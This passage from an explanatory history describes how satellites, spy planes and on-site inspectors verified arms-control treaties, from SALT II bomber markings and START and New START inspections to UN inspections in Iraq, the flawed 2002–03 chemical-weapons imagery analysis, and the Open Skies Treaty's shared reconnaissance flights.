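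The Air Force then proposed adding strakelets to its 96 newer B-52H bombers as well, at a cost of $35 million. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, questioned this in *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982). The Air Force planned to convert every B-52H, so there would be no unconverted ones to tell apart from the rest. The B-52H's larger engines already distinguished it from the B-52G, as the Soviet side had recognised during the talks, and engineers said it did not need the extra cooling. GAO suggested that painted markings might be enough if the aircraft needed marks at all. It recommended not installing strakelets without proof of need, and lists that recommendation as implemented.

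Thomas Dewey, a critic of arms control, warned in *The Verification Issue* (1987), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, that marks of this kind could mislead as well as inform. A dishonest owner could install the missile equipment and leave off the fairings. SALT II had no inspectors to look inside the aircraft, so catching this would have depended on other signs, such as crews loading missiles in the open.

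### Observing an unratified treaty

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 left little prospect of US Senate approval. But both countries kept broadly to its terms until 1986, a year after it would have expired, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States dismantled old Poseidon submarines and their missile tubes to stay under the treaty's ceiling of 1,320 as the Air Force converted more B-52s, the Los Angeles Times explained in *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

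On 28 November 1986 the United States brought its 131st cruise missile bomber into service without dismantling anything. That one aircraft broke SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 cruise missile bombers and launchers for MIRVed missiles, so the country must have had 1,190 of the launchers at the time. The White House memorandum that set out the plan, Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1986), described this as leaving "technical observance" of the treaty. Moscow had declared in May that it would no longer consider itself bound if the Americans went over the limits, but a Soviet spokesman now said there was "no reason for us to hurry up with any action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts*.

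President Ronald Reagan justified the decision by accusing the Soviet Union of violations. According to a Pentagon paper attached to the memorandum, the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit on the total number of launchers and bombers, hidden which missiles belonged to which launchers during tests, and encrypted the radio signals that missiles sent back in flight. The Pentagon also accused it of developing a forbidden second new type of intercontinental missile, the SS-25, which travelled on a large truck. Moscow maintained that the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile.

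Satellite images were good evidence for the first accusation but poor evidence for the last, that the SS-25 was a new type of missile. Under SALT II, a missile was a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of warheads and related equipment it could deliver) differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing missile's. For a missile 1.8 m wide, 5 per cent is 9 cm, about the smallest detail the best satellites could show, and a closed canister hid the SS-25 anyway. Analysts could estimate its throw-weight from signals sent during flight tests, but the Soviet Union encrypted them.

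### Garages with sliding roofs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and required both countries to destroy theirs, along with the launchers, within three years (State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987).

The main Soviet missile in this class was the SS-20, which was about 17 m long and travelled on a truck. Crews kept the trucks in garages with sliding roofs, through which they could fire the missiles. Dewey pointed out that American satellites counted garages and canisters, not missiles. Estimates ranged from one to five spare missiles per launcher. A crew could hide an SS-20 in any tunnel or moderately large building.

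In Dewey's example of a wrong starting count, the Soviet Union accepts an American estimate of 440 SS-20 launchers but really has 800. If both sides agreed to cut by half, the West would expect 220 to remain. Dewey put the real remainder at 400, but a cheating state would destroy only the 220 it was expected to destroy, leaving 580. Under a complete ban, any SS-20 seen after the deadline would be a violation, whatever the starting count. A ban also outlaws the test flights and exercises that keep crews and missiles ready, though it doesn't make a hidden missile easier to find.

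The SS-25 made the INF Treaty's ban on the SS-20 harder to verify. The treaty allowed the SS-25 because it was an intercontinental missile, but its launcher and bases looked very much like those of the SS-20, and the Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases to house it. Satellite images of a closed garage could not show which missile was inside.

The negotiators therefore required the Soviet Union to show its SS-25s on request. Under Article XII, the United States could ask to see a base up to six times a year. Within six hours of a request, crews had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the base, drive the launchers out with their missiles, and leave them uncovered until 12 hours after the request. This gave satellites at least six hours to photograph them. The United States could time its requests to suit its satellites.

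This arrangement was temporary, because both sides expected a treaty on long-range weapons to replace it.

### START I: displays and cut-up bombers

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, signed on 31 July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Under the treaty's counting rules, each type of missile counted as an agreed number of warheads, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18, and a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could hold.

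START I extended the displays to both countries and to bombers. Each side could make seven requests a year, but no more than two for the same base. A request could cover either the road-mobile launchers at one missile base, up to a tenth of the other side's total, or all the bombers at one air base, except any that crews could not readily move. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. Crews opened the garage roofs, parked the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them, and towed bombers out of their hangars.

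Displays helped with counting, but they covered only what was at the base. They could confirm a declared number or show that it was too low, but they could not rule out weapons elsewhere, such as a launcher hidden in a forest or a spare missile in a shed.

Bombers were also destroyed in view of satellites. Workers at an elimination site cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not a joint, removed the wings, and cut the remaining fuselage in two near where the wings had joined it. They left the five pieces on the ground for about three months. American crews cut up hundreds of B-52s this way in the Arizona desert, some with a heavy steel blade dropped from a crane. Cutting away from the joints made the aircraft impractical to reassemble, and the wait gave Russian satellites many chances to photograph the pieces.

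### Why these treaties had inspectors as well

Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy their INF missiles, visited former missile bases at short notice, and monitored a missile factory in each country around the clock. START I had more kinds of inspection, including one in which inspectors counted the warheads on a missile. The treaties added these inspections even though satellites had improved since 1972.

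On-site inspection was needed partly because satellite images could not show what was inside the canisters and railway cars in which missiles left the factory, and someone had to check that they were not SS-20s. Satellites could be used to count SS-18 silos, but not to check whether a particular missile carried more than the ten warheads that the counting rule assumed. Deep cuts made such uncertainty more serious, because a few hundred hidden warheads matter more when forces are small.

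Politics also played a part. According to Dewey, the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, meaning more emphasis on inspection on the ground. Critics had attacked SALT II as unverifiable, and a new treaty had to get through the same Senate. But inspection was possible only because Gorbachev accepted it, after decades of Soviet refusal. In August 1987, Dewey saw no sign in the Geneva talks that Moscow would admit inspectors in any meaningful way, but it agreed to do so less than four months later.

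Dewey did not think inspectors were enough either. A missile factory could be small, look like any other plant, and be anywhere in a vast country. Inspectors would learn little at a declared factory if the illegal missiles came from another one. They needed satellites and other intelligence to work out where to look.

### What satellites and inspectors checked under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010 and which expired in February 2026, set three limits on each side:

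- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missile launchers and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

A launcher counted as deployed if it contained a missile. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between.

Satellites could check much of the data on launchers. They could find new silos, count submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and watch the few factories that built submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. They could not count warheads or easily tell one missile truck from another.

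Inspectors dealt with both problems, though only by sampling. Every missile, mobile launcher and bomber had its own identifying number, and inspectors checked the numbers they found against the declared lists. A single unlisted number would have been evidence of cheating, so inspectors did not need to see every missile at once.

To check the number of warheads, inspectors chose one deployed missile at a base. The hosts either let them view its front section in the launcher or took the section to another building, with the inspectors keeping the vehicle that carried it in sight so that nobody could remove a warhead on the way. Covers hid the warheads' design, so the inspectors counted the bumps under them. If the hosts said that one of the covered objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Russia complained that the rigid covers on American Trident submarine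 missiles could conceal more than the eight warheads each missile was supposed to carry.

Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites. If a state had overloaded one missile in ten and inspectors made ten warhead counts, each on a missile picked at random, they would miss the cheating about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Over several years the chance of escaping detection would become small, but a state that overloaded only a few missiles might still go undetected.

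The counting rules had changed a good deal since SALT II:

| Treaty | How a missile counted | How a bomber counted |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | As MIRVed if its type had ever been tested with several independently aimed warheads | As a cruise missile carrier if its type included carriers, unless it looked different |
| START I, 1991 | As an agreed number of warheads for its type | As one warhead, or more if equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
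| New START, 2010 | As the number of warheads actually on it | As one warhead |

New START's rule for missiles was more accurate than START I's and required inspectors to check it. Its rule for bombers was less realistic. A B-52H can carry up to 20 cruise missiles but counted as one warhead. According to Morić and Korda, American and Russian bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. Counting each bomber as one warhead was a compromise that made bombers easy to count from above.

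Mobile launchers remained hard to check even with inspectors in the country. After the Americans named a base to inspect, Russian crews had an hour to stop all movement there, and American inspectors found that this was often long enough to drive launchers out. Inspectors were also not allowed inside the buildings where the two countries stored spare warheads.

Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. This became an unplanned test of how much the United States could tell from a distance. In January 2025 the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any "large-scale activity" above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations without inspectors. However, the State Department's wording allows for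 smaller excesses, since a government can judge the scale of a rival's force from satellites and other intelligence without knowing its exact number of warheads.

### A fin about 30 cm long

Under New START, bombers also needed a distinguishing mark. Before 2015, every B-52H could deliver nuclear weapons. To meet the treaty's limits, which took effect in February 2018, the United States converted some of them to carry only conventional weapons. Scappatura and Tanter (2024), in *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers*, counted 46 nuclear-capable aircraft and 30 conventional ones in the active fleet. Only the nuclear-capable bombers have a small fin on each side of the fuselage.

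The fins are about 30 cm long. In the sharpest ordinary commercial images, which have 30 cm resolution, a fin would fill about one pixel and could easily disappear against the fuselage. At the 10 cm resolution of the American satellite picture that Trump posted in 2019, it would be about three pixels long. Morić and Korda think that a sharper satellite might detect the fins in good weather, especially when a low sun casts long shadows.

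The strakelets of SALT II had to work without inspectors, so the United States put them where satellites could photograph them. Under New START, inspectors could walk up to the aircraft, so a fin the length of a ruler was enough. Anyone near an airfield with a good camera can also photograph the fins. Scappatura and Tanter used photographs taken from the ground, many by aviation enthusiasts, and matched the fins with the numbers painted on each aircraft's nose and tail. They classified 75 of the 76 active bombers with high confidence, which would not have been possible with commercial satellite images.

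They wanted to help people in countries that American B-52s visit, such as Australia, find out whether the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons. US policy is to neither confirm nor deny that its aircraft have nuclear weapons on board, and the fin shows only whether an aircraft can carry them.

A missing fin also reliably shows that a bomber is non-nuclear only if the conversion was effective and lasting. Russian inspectors long doubted that they could confirm from what they saw that the conversions were permanent, partly because the United States did not want to reveal some electronic equipment. In June 2024 both houses of Congress adopted amendments calling for the Air Force to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again.

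### The 9M729: a breach that a photograph does not show

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 km, the lower end of the banned range.

Satellites could photograph the 9M729's launcher, but the vehicle did not prove a violation. American officials said that it closely resembled the launcher for the Iskander, a shorter-range system that the treaty allowed. Whether a cruise missile was legal depended on its range, which is determined largely by its engine and how much fuel it holds. In his introduction to Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles and SALT II, the editor Robert O'Neill had warned that nobody could reliably deduce a cruise missile's range from its exterior, its test flights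 or what carried it.

The SALT II negotiators had tried to manage this problem for missiles on aircraft. If a state tested a cruise missile beyond 600 km, all missiles of that type counted as long-range, and shorter-range types had to look different from long-range ones. Test flights can prove that a missile is long-range but not that it is shorter-range, because a state can always end a test early.

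According to Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked illegal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a missile that could fly a forbidden distance and be launched from a truck. To make this case, American analysts had to know how far each missile flew and that both kinds of test used the same type. The United States did not publish the data outsiders would have needed to check this.

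A declassified study in the NRO's files had made the more general point that limits on the quality of weapons are usually harder to verify than limits on their number. It added that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify, even when something else matters more. The INF negotiators had avoided that temptation by banning missiles within a band of ranges. At first this caused few verification problems, because the SS-20 was a known missile with known bases. Compliance was harder to verify for a new missile with a disputed range, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

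In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed the launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and gave the maximum range as 480 km. The United States did not attend. It wanted Russia to destroy the missiles, and seeing the canister gave no more evidence of their range than a satellite picture would have. On 2 February the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the treaty ended that August.

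## Iraq, 1991–2003: aerial pictures with and without inspectors

Satellites and spy planes photographed Iraq from 1991 until the American-led invasion of March 2003. Foreign inspectors worked there only from 1991 to 1998 and again for less than four months before the war. Iraq therefore shows how useful the same kinds of pictures were with and without inspectors on the ground.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required the country to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with any ballistic missile able to fly more than 150 km. The Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to enforce this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear plants around the world, inspected the nuclear sites with UNSCOM's help. UNMOVIC, which later replaced UNSCOM, recalled that many of those involved had expected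 the work to take about a year.

### A borrowed U-2

The inspectors chose many of their sites from intelligence that governments gave them, some of it from agents and some from overhead pictures. According to two of the inspectors in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), officials listed targets with the reasons for visiting each, picked a team with the right skills, and revised the list after every visit. The IAEA had never worked like this; its directors had refused to deal with intelligence agencies.

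The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, which began flying over Iraq on 12 August 1991. When inspectors revived the arrangement in 2003, American crews operated the plane, but it carried UN insignia and flew at the inspectors' direction, according to UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003). An aircraft can stay over a district while inspectors drive towards a site, so it may photograph trucks leaving by the back gate that a satellite passing over in a few minutes would probably miss.

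Iraq had accepted aerial reconnaissance in an exchange of letters that May, under heavy pressure from the Security Council, but it called the flights spying under UN cover and asked for confirmation that the photographs would stay with the UN. The complaint had some basis, because American warplanes patrolled large parts of Iraq for most of the decade and pictures of Iraqi bases would help them choose targets.

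The U-2 arrived too late for the inspectors' most dramatic discovery, in June 1991. For that they relied on American satellites.

### The magnets at Tarmiya

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which a bomb needs in concentrated form. In 1982 Iraqi scientists began working on extracting it with magnets. They turned uranium into a beam of charged atoms and sent it through a strong magnetic field, which bent its path. If the atoms have the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of their mass, so the lighter uranium-235 turns slightly more tightly than uranium-238. On a path with a radius of about 1 m, the two radii differ by about 6 mm, and after half a circle the two kinds land about 13 mm apart, in separate collectors.

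The magnets have to be large to produce even this small gap, and the method is slow. One beam at Iraq's design current of 0.15 amperes would process about 32 g of uranium a day, containing less than a quarter of a gram of uranium-235. A weapons programme therefore needs many beams and a lot of electricity. American scientists had used the method in the Second World War, but specialists had since come to see it as a poor choice.

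Iraq developed its machines at Tuwaitha, a declared research centre that IAEA inspectors visited. Their job was to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and they did not search the other buildings. Iraq then built a production plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad.

During the war, American analysts knew of the buildings at Tarmiya but thought they might house centrifuges (spinning machines that also enrich uranium) or a missile factory. Early in the fighting, a plane that had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and the Americans concluded that the place was important. Without knowing what either plant was for, they destroyed Tarmiya and a complex at Ash Sharqat, in the north, whose buildings they recognised from the air as identical.

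Several of the usual clues were missing. Tarmiya had no visible air defences and no rows of fences, although inspectors later learned that the surrounding area was closed to outsiders. Its main power line ran underground. Davis and Kay also blame the assumption, shared by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts, that no country would choose magnets.

The first UN team to reach Tarmiya ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. The inspectors found more than 120 one-megawatt transformers beside the main hall, enough to supply far more electricity than either would need. A defector who said he had worked on the magnets fled Iraq during the visit, and his account helped them understand the site.

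### The chase at Fallujah

In May and early June 1991, observers saw Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large discs near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. They spotted more than 20 discs on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins. The discs were magnet parts up to 4.5 m across, so they were easy to see from above.

On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military site at Abu Ghraib where the equipment had gone. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at a second compound, near Fallujah, which analysts had pinpointed from satellite photographs (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Guards again refused them entry but let some climb a water tower inside the fence. From there they watched about 100 trucks leave by the rear. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed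 it while Iraqi security men fired shots.

Iraq then assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors spend two days confirming that it did not carry what they had photographed. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes after more pressure from the UN. Satellite images had led the inspectors to one compound among Iraq's many military sites, but looking under a tarpaulin or questioning a driver required people on the ground.

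When the bombing began, eight magnetic separators were running at Tarmiya and Iraq was assembling 17 more. With all 70 planned machines working as designed, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. By Iraq's account it had made about 600 g, enriched to an average of only 4 per cent. The plant therefore appeared in pictures before it had made enough material for a bomb, but nobody had known what the pictures showed.

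The centrifuge programme was easier to hide because the machines are small. Its main site, Rashdiya, stood just outside Baghdad, and the Americans did not bomb it because they did not know its purpose, according to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003), published by ISIS, a research institute in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the American target list of 16 January 1991 contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually uncovered more than 20.

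Some of the best evidence was in documents. In September 1991 inspectors searching offices in Baghdad found calculations for a nuclear bomb. In a second building, across the street from hotels where inspection teams had been staying for months, they found the programme's purchasing and staff records. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before they could leave with copies.

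### Tanker trucks and a new estimate

When UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence lost one of its main sources on Iraqi weapons. For the next four years it depended heavily on satellites and a few informants and defectors.

In the spring of 2002 satellites photographed trucks carrying cargo to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. *A desert mirage* (Diamond 2004) describes one picture of trailer trucks with canvas-covered loads lined up beside a bunker in the western desert. At about 11 sites analysts also saw signs they associated with chemical weapons, most importantly a distinctive kind of tanker truck. When Iraqi forces moved chemical shells in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, they had used such trucks to wash down people and equipment after a leak.

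In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it made in the past year. They had previously put the stock at 100 tonnes or less and had seen no sign of large-scale production. The new conclusion rested on a chain of reasoning:

1. Tanker trucks were present at the depots.
2. The tankers meant that the cargo was chemical.
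3. So many shipments meant that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
4. Iraq must therefore have restarted production.

Only the first of these was visible. If each of the other three had been 80 per cent likely given the one before, the chance that all were true would have been about 51 per cent (0.8³). The estimate nevertheless stated flatly that Iraq had resumed production.

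The second step had a precedent. The CIA had found that a decontamination vehicle was at the Khamisiyah depot in southern Iraq in 1984, and *Khamisiyah A Historical Perspective on Related Intelligence*, its review of the case, records that chemical weapons were stored there as early as 1985. This showed that such vehicles could accompany chemical weapons, but not how often they turned up at depots that had none.

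In March 2002 the Americans also began photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites much more often, which was when analysts began to notice the extra truck traffic. Photographing a depot four times as often produces about four times as many pictures of trucks, even if the traffic stays the same. Some depots had no regular earlier pictures to compare with, and some analysts did not know that the schedule had changed.

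### Four bunkers at Taji

The United States government released more than 70 pictures of Iraq between the autumn of 2002 and April 2003, most of them from satellites, according to the National Security Archive. The best known appeared on 5 February 2003, when Colin Powell, the secretary of state, argued before the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

In his *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (Powell, 2003), he showed 15 ammunition bunkers at Taji, north of Baghdad, and said that four of them held chemical munitions. He offered two close-up pictures as proof:

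| In the pictures | Powell's explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A truck near a bunker | A decontamination vehicle, in case of a leak | A water truck, in case ordinary explosives caught fire |
| A small building beside the bunker | Special guards and leak detectors inside | Ordinary depot security |
| Truck and tents gone on 22 December, as UN vehicles arrive | Iraq had been tipped off and had cleaned up | Routine movements between the two pictures |

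The guards and leak detectors were indoors, where no satellite could have photographed them. Analysts must have inferred their presence from other intelligence or from what they knew of similar depots. Powell also treated the truck's presence as a sign of chemical weapons and its absence as a sign of concealment. By that reasoning, the inspectors' failure to find anything at Taji supported his case, and it is hard to see what picture of the bunkers could have counted against it.

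State Department analysts had warned Powell about a passage of this kind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, they told him that Iraq's explanation for a supposed decontamination vehicle circling a suspected chemical site might be plausible. Iraq said the activity was an exercise with conventional explosives, and the analysts noted that water trucks are common at such exercises. The newspaper does not name the site, but the description fits Taji.

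Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, responded on 14 February in his *Briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003). He commented on only one of Powell's examples, the trucks at the munitions depot. Iraq had declared the site and would have expected inspectors to visit. The two pictures had been taken several weeks apart, which Powell had not mentioned. Blix said the movement "could just as easily have been a routine activity". He claimed only that the pictures could not show whether Powell was right.

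### What investigators found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It investigated 11 sites where analysts had suspected chemical shipments and thoroughly inspected the two with the strongest signs, but found no chemical munitions at either.

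American imagery analysts then re-examined their pictures of a barracks at Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites. With help from the site's former commanders, they concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Powell had told the Council that Iraq scraped away the topsoil there to remove traces of chemicals, but the original report on the pictures had added that crews at ammunition depots often clear the ground to prevent fires.

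In *WMD Powell Conclusions* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee called much of the material that the CIA had supplied or cleared for Powell's speech "overstated, misleading, or incorrect". In 2005, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported that analysts had relied too much on the tanker trucks and had dropped the doubts about each step of their reasoning as they moved to the next.

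The pictures were clear enough to show the trucks, but a tanker beside a bunker has more than one possible explanation. Suppose tankers stand beside 90 per cent of bunkers with chemical shells and 45 per cent of bunkers with ordinary ones. Seeing a tanker then doubles the odds that the shells are chemical. An analyst who was already 80 per cent sure that they were chemical would become 89 per cent sure, while one who began at 20 per cent would reach only 33 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same picture, and they would disagree mostly because they started with different beliefs.

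Analysts had reason to be suspicious from the start, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had driven banned equipment away from inspectors in 1991. Reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories also made some analysts more confident, but those reports relied heavily on one Iraqi defector who later proved unreliable.

A commercial satellite picture from August 2002 showed new foundations at Tuwaitha, the old nuclear centre. GlobalSecurity's *Tuwaitha* gave the floor area of one building as 16,800 square feet (about 1,560 square metres) and its intended purpose as "unidentified". Any use inferred from the picture alone would have been a guess.

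### Were the inspectors correcting the error?

By mid-February 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. It had found no chemical or biological weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. Blix said his inspectors had never seen convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming, which weakened Powell's explanation for the empty bunkers at Taji.

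Inspectors had also visited sites that intelligence agencies suspected and found conventional munitions at some of them. Iraq was evidently moving ordinary weapons around the country, which was another possible explanation for the trucks. But the inspections revealed a violation too, when experts used Iraq's own data to establish that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the legal limit of 150 km.

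Inspectors could not settle whether Iraq still had about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents that, an Iraqi document suggested, were unaccounted for. Iraq said that it had destroyed its old stocks in 1991, but it had kept too few records to prove this, and experts doubted that they could measure how much had been poured into the ground years earlier. Blix told the Council that it should neither assume that the agents still existed nor rule it out. As in Cuba in 1962, nobody outside the country had a reliable figure for how much there had been to begin with.

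Powell argued that this was Iraq's problem, since the resolution required Iraq to give up its weapons and did not require inspectors to find them. His reading was fair, but it left Washington little reason to change its mind when inspectors found nothing. According to the United Nations, France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, argued on 14 February that inspections had not been carried through to the end. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) reported that the agency's teams had only just moved from reconnaissance to investigation.

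Iraq had also refused the U-2 flights until February, and the first took place a few days after Blix's briefing. UNMOVIC planned to add French and Russian aircraft and German drones, and to survey truck movements in particular. These surveys might have shown whether the traffic at the depots was routine, but there was little time for them. *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003), from that April, records that the UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March and that the war began the next day.

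The inspections were correcting particular mistakes, such as the belief that truck movements implied chemical weapons. They had not shown that Iraq had no chemical weapons, and a few more months of inspections might not have persuaded a government that already saw an empty bunker as evidence of deceit.

After the invasion, UNMOVIC continued to monitor Iraq's known weapons sites from outside the country, using satellite pictures. UNMOVIC (2004) reported that by early 2004 the pictures showed that whole buildings that had held UN-monitored equipment were gone, including a store at Shurnokh that had still been standing in May 2003. UNMOVIC had nobody in Iraq to find out where the equipment had gone.

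## The Open Skies Treaty, 1992–2021: shared aerial photographs

The members of the Treaty on Open Skies chose to accept reconnaissance flights from one another, whereas Iraq had accepted them because it had lost a war. Twenty-seven members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Each could fly an unarmed aircraft with cameras over any part of another member's territory, and had to accept such flights over its own.

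President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea in May 1989, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, and talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact began the following February. The flights were meant mainly to make neighbours less nervous about each other's armies, and the treaty limits no weapons. Its preamble also mentions helping to check other arms agreements, and some governments hoped to use the flights to monitor a separate treaty on tanks and other conventional forces in Europe. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress written during the talks, judged that negotiators had designed the flights largely "for their symbolic effect".

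The treaty could not take effect until every signatory with a large share of the flights had ratified it. Russia was slow to ratify it, and the treaty entered into force only on 1 January 2002. The treaty later had 34 members.

### Who could fly over whom

Each member had to accept a fixed number of flights a year. The number was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for larger European states such as Germany and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. A member could not make more flights than it had to accept, and it could not use more than half of another member's quota. Spain, for example, had to accept four flights, so no single state could make more than two of them (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Open Skies Treaty*, 2017).

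The same rule would have let the United States and Russia fly over each other 21 times a year, but the first distribution gave the United States only eight flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus together received four flights over the United States and 22 over Canada and western Europe. Members renegotiated the shares every autumn. Most had no suitable aircraft, so they borrowed one or joined another member's flight, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission in Vienna.

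A flight from Kubinka, near Moscow, could be at most 5,000 km long, and its cameras could photograph the ground up to 50 km to either side. It could cover no more than 500,000 square kilometres, about 3 per cent of Russia, and eight such flights would have covered less than a quarter of the country. The flights were better suited to looking at known bases than to searching for hidden ones.

### One flight, from notice to negative

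Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives the full text of the treaty, including the rules for each flight. If Norway wanted to photograph north-western Russia, for example, it had to notify Russia and all the other members at least 72 hours before arriving. The notice gave the crew's names and passport numbers, the type of aircraft and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had 24 hours to reply, and could insist that Norway use a Russian aircraft.

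If the Norwegians brought their own aircraft, Russian officials met it and checked that covers still blocked the camera openings. The crew could not remove these covers from inside, so they could not take pictures on the way in. Inspectors then examined the aircraft and its sensors, partly to look for hidden equipment, since the treaty banned devices for recording radio and other electronic signals.

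Next the Norwegians submitted their route. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes, for reasons such as dangerous weather or a closed airfield, but no change could put any part of the country off limits. If the two sides had not agreed after eight hours, the Norwegians could go home without using up one of their flights. Otherwise they took off at least 24 hours after submitting the route. They had to fly straight from point to point, without circling or crossing their own track. On a large aircraft, two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew with them, plus another monitor for each sensor control station.

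The flight had to end within 96 hours of the crew's arrival in Russia. Officials from both countries watched as the crew sealed the film in containers, and Russian officials could follow it to the laboratory. Norway kept the negative and gave Russia a copy made directly from it. Norway sent every other member a report on the flight within seven days of the crew's departure, and any of them could order copies of the pictures.

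Even with the shortest notice, getting the photographs could take 18 days: three for the notice, four for the visit, one for the departure and ten for developing the film. That was too slow to warn of an attack, though digital cameras later removed the need to develop film.

The notice also helped host countries hide military activity. The Congressional Research Service (2019) pointed out that 72 hours' notice gave a host time to suspend sensitive exercises. The host knew the exact route at least 24 hours before the flight, which was enough time to drive trucks into sheds but not to conceal a runway or a new barracks.

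### Why nobody could use a sharper camera

The treaty limited photographs and video to a ground resolution of 30 cm, thermal images to 50 cm and radar images to 3 m. The sensors also had to be commercially available to all members, which ruled out secret cameras.

According to the American table of 1996, an analyst can identify a vehicle precisely at a resolution of 30 cm but needs about 6 cm to describe its equipment. Members could therefore count a neighbour's tanks and name the model without learning much about how it was built. The 30 cm cap limited the exposure that makes states reluctant to accept inspection.

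The smallest detail a given camera can resolve is proportional to its distance from the ground, so governments enforced the 30 cm limit mainly by setting a minimum height for each camera. Americans used their main camera from 35,000 feet (10.7 km) to stay within the limit, according to Drell and Stubbs in *Realizing the Full Potential of the Open Skies Treaty*. From 7,000 feet, a fifth of the height, it would have resolved 6 cm. All members had the right to help certify the sensors on a type of aircraft before it entered service, and a host had to provide a ground target over which crews could test them.

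### What the flights offered that satellites did not

Open Skies photographs were unclassified, so governments could show them publicly, which the CIA could not do with its U-2 photographs in 1956. Each photograph also had witnesses from both countries, and the state it showed held its own copy. Anyone could alter a copy, but the other side could expose the change by producing the original or its duplicate, so the Wilson Quarterly (2021) only slightly overstates the case in calling such pictures tamper-proof. The two sides could still disagree about what a truck in the picture was doing.

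States without spy satellites gained the most, as the Office of Technology Assessment had expected. In May 1991, before the treaty existed, Hungary and Romania had agreed to allow four flights a year over each other. Under Open Skies, a small country could join a larger neighbour's flight or pay for copies of pictures that others had taken. Drell and Stubbs report that even the United States had requested film from 84 missions flown by other members, and that it had handled 23 requests for pictures from its own missions.

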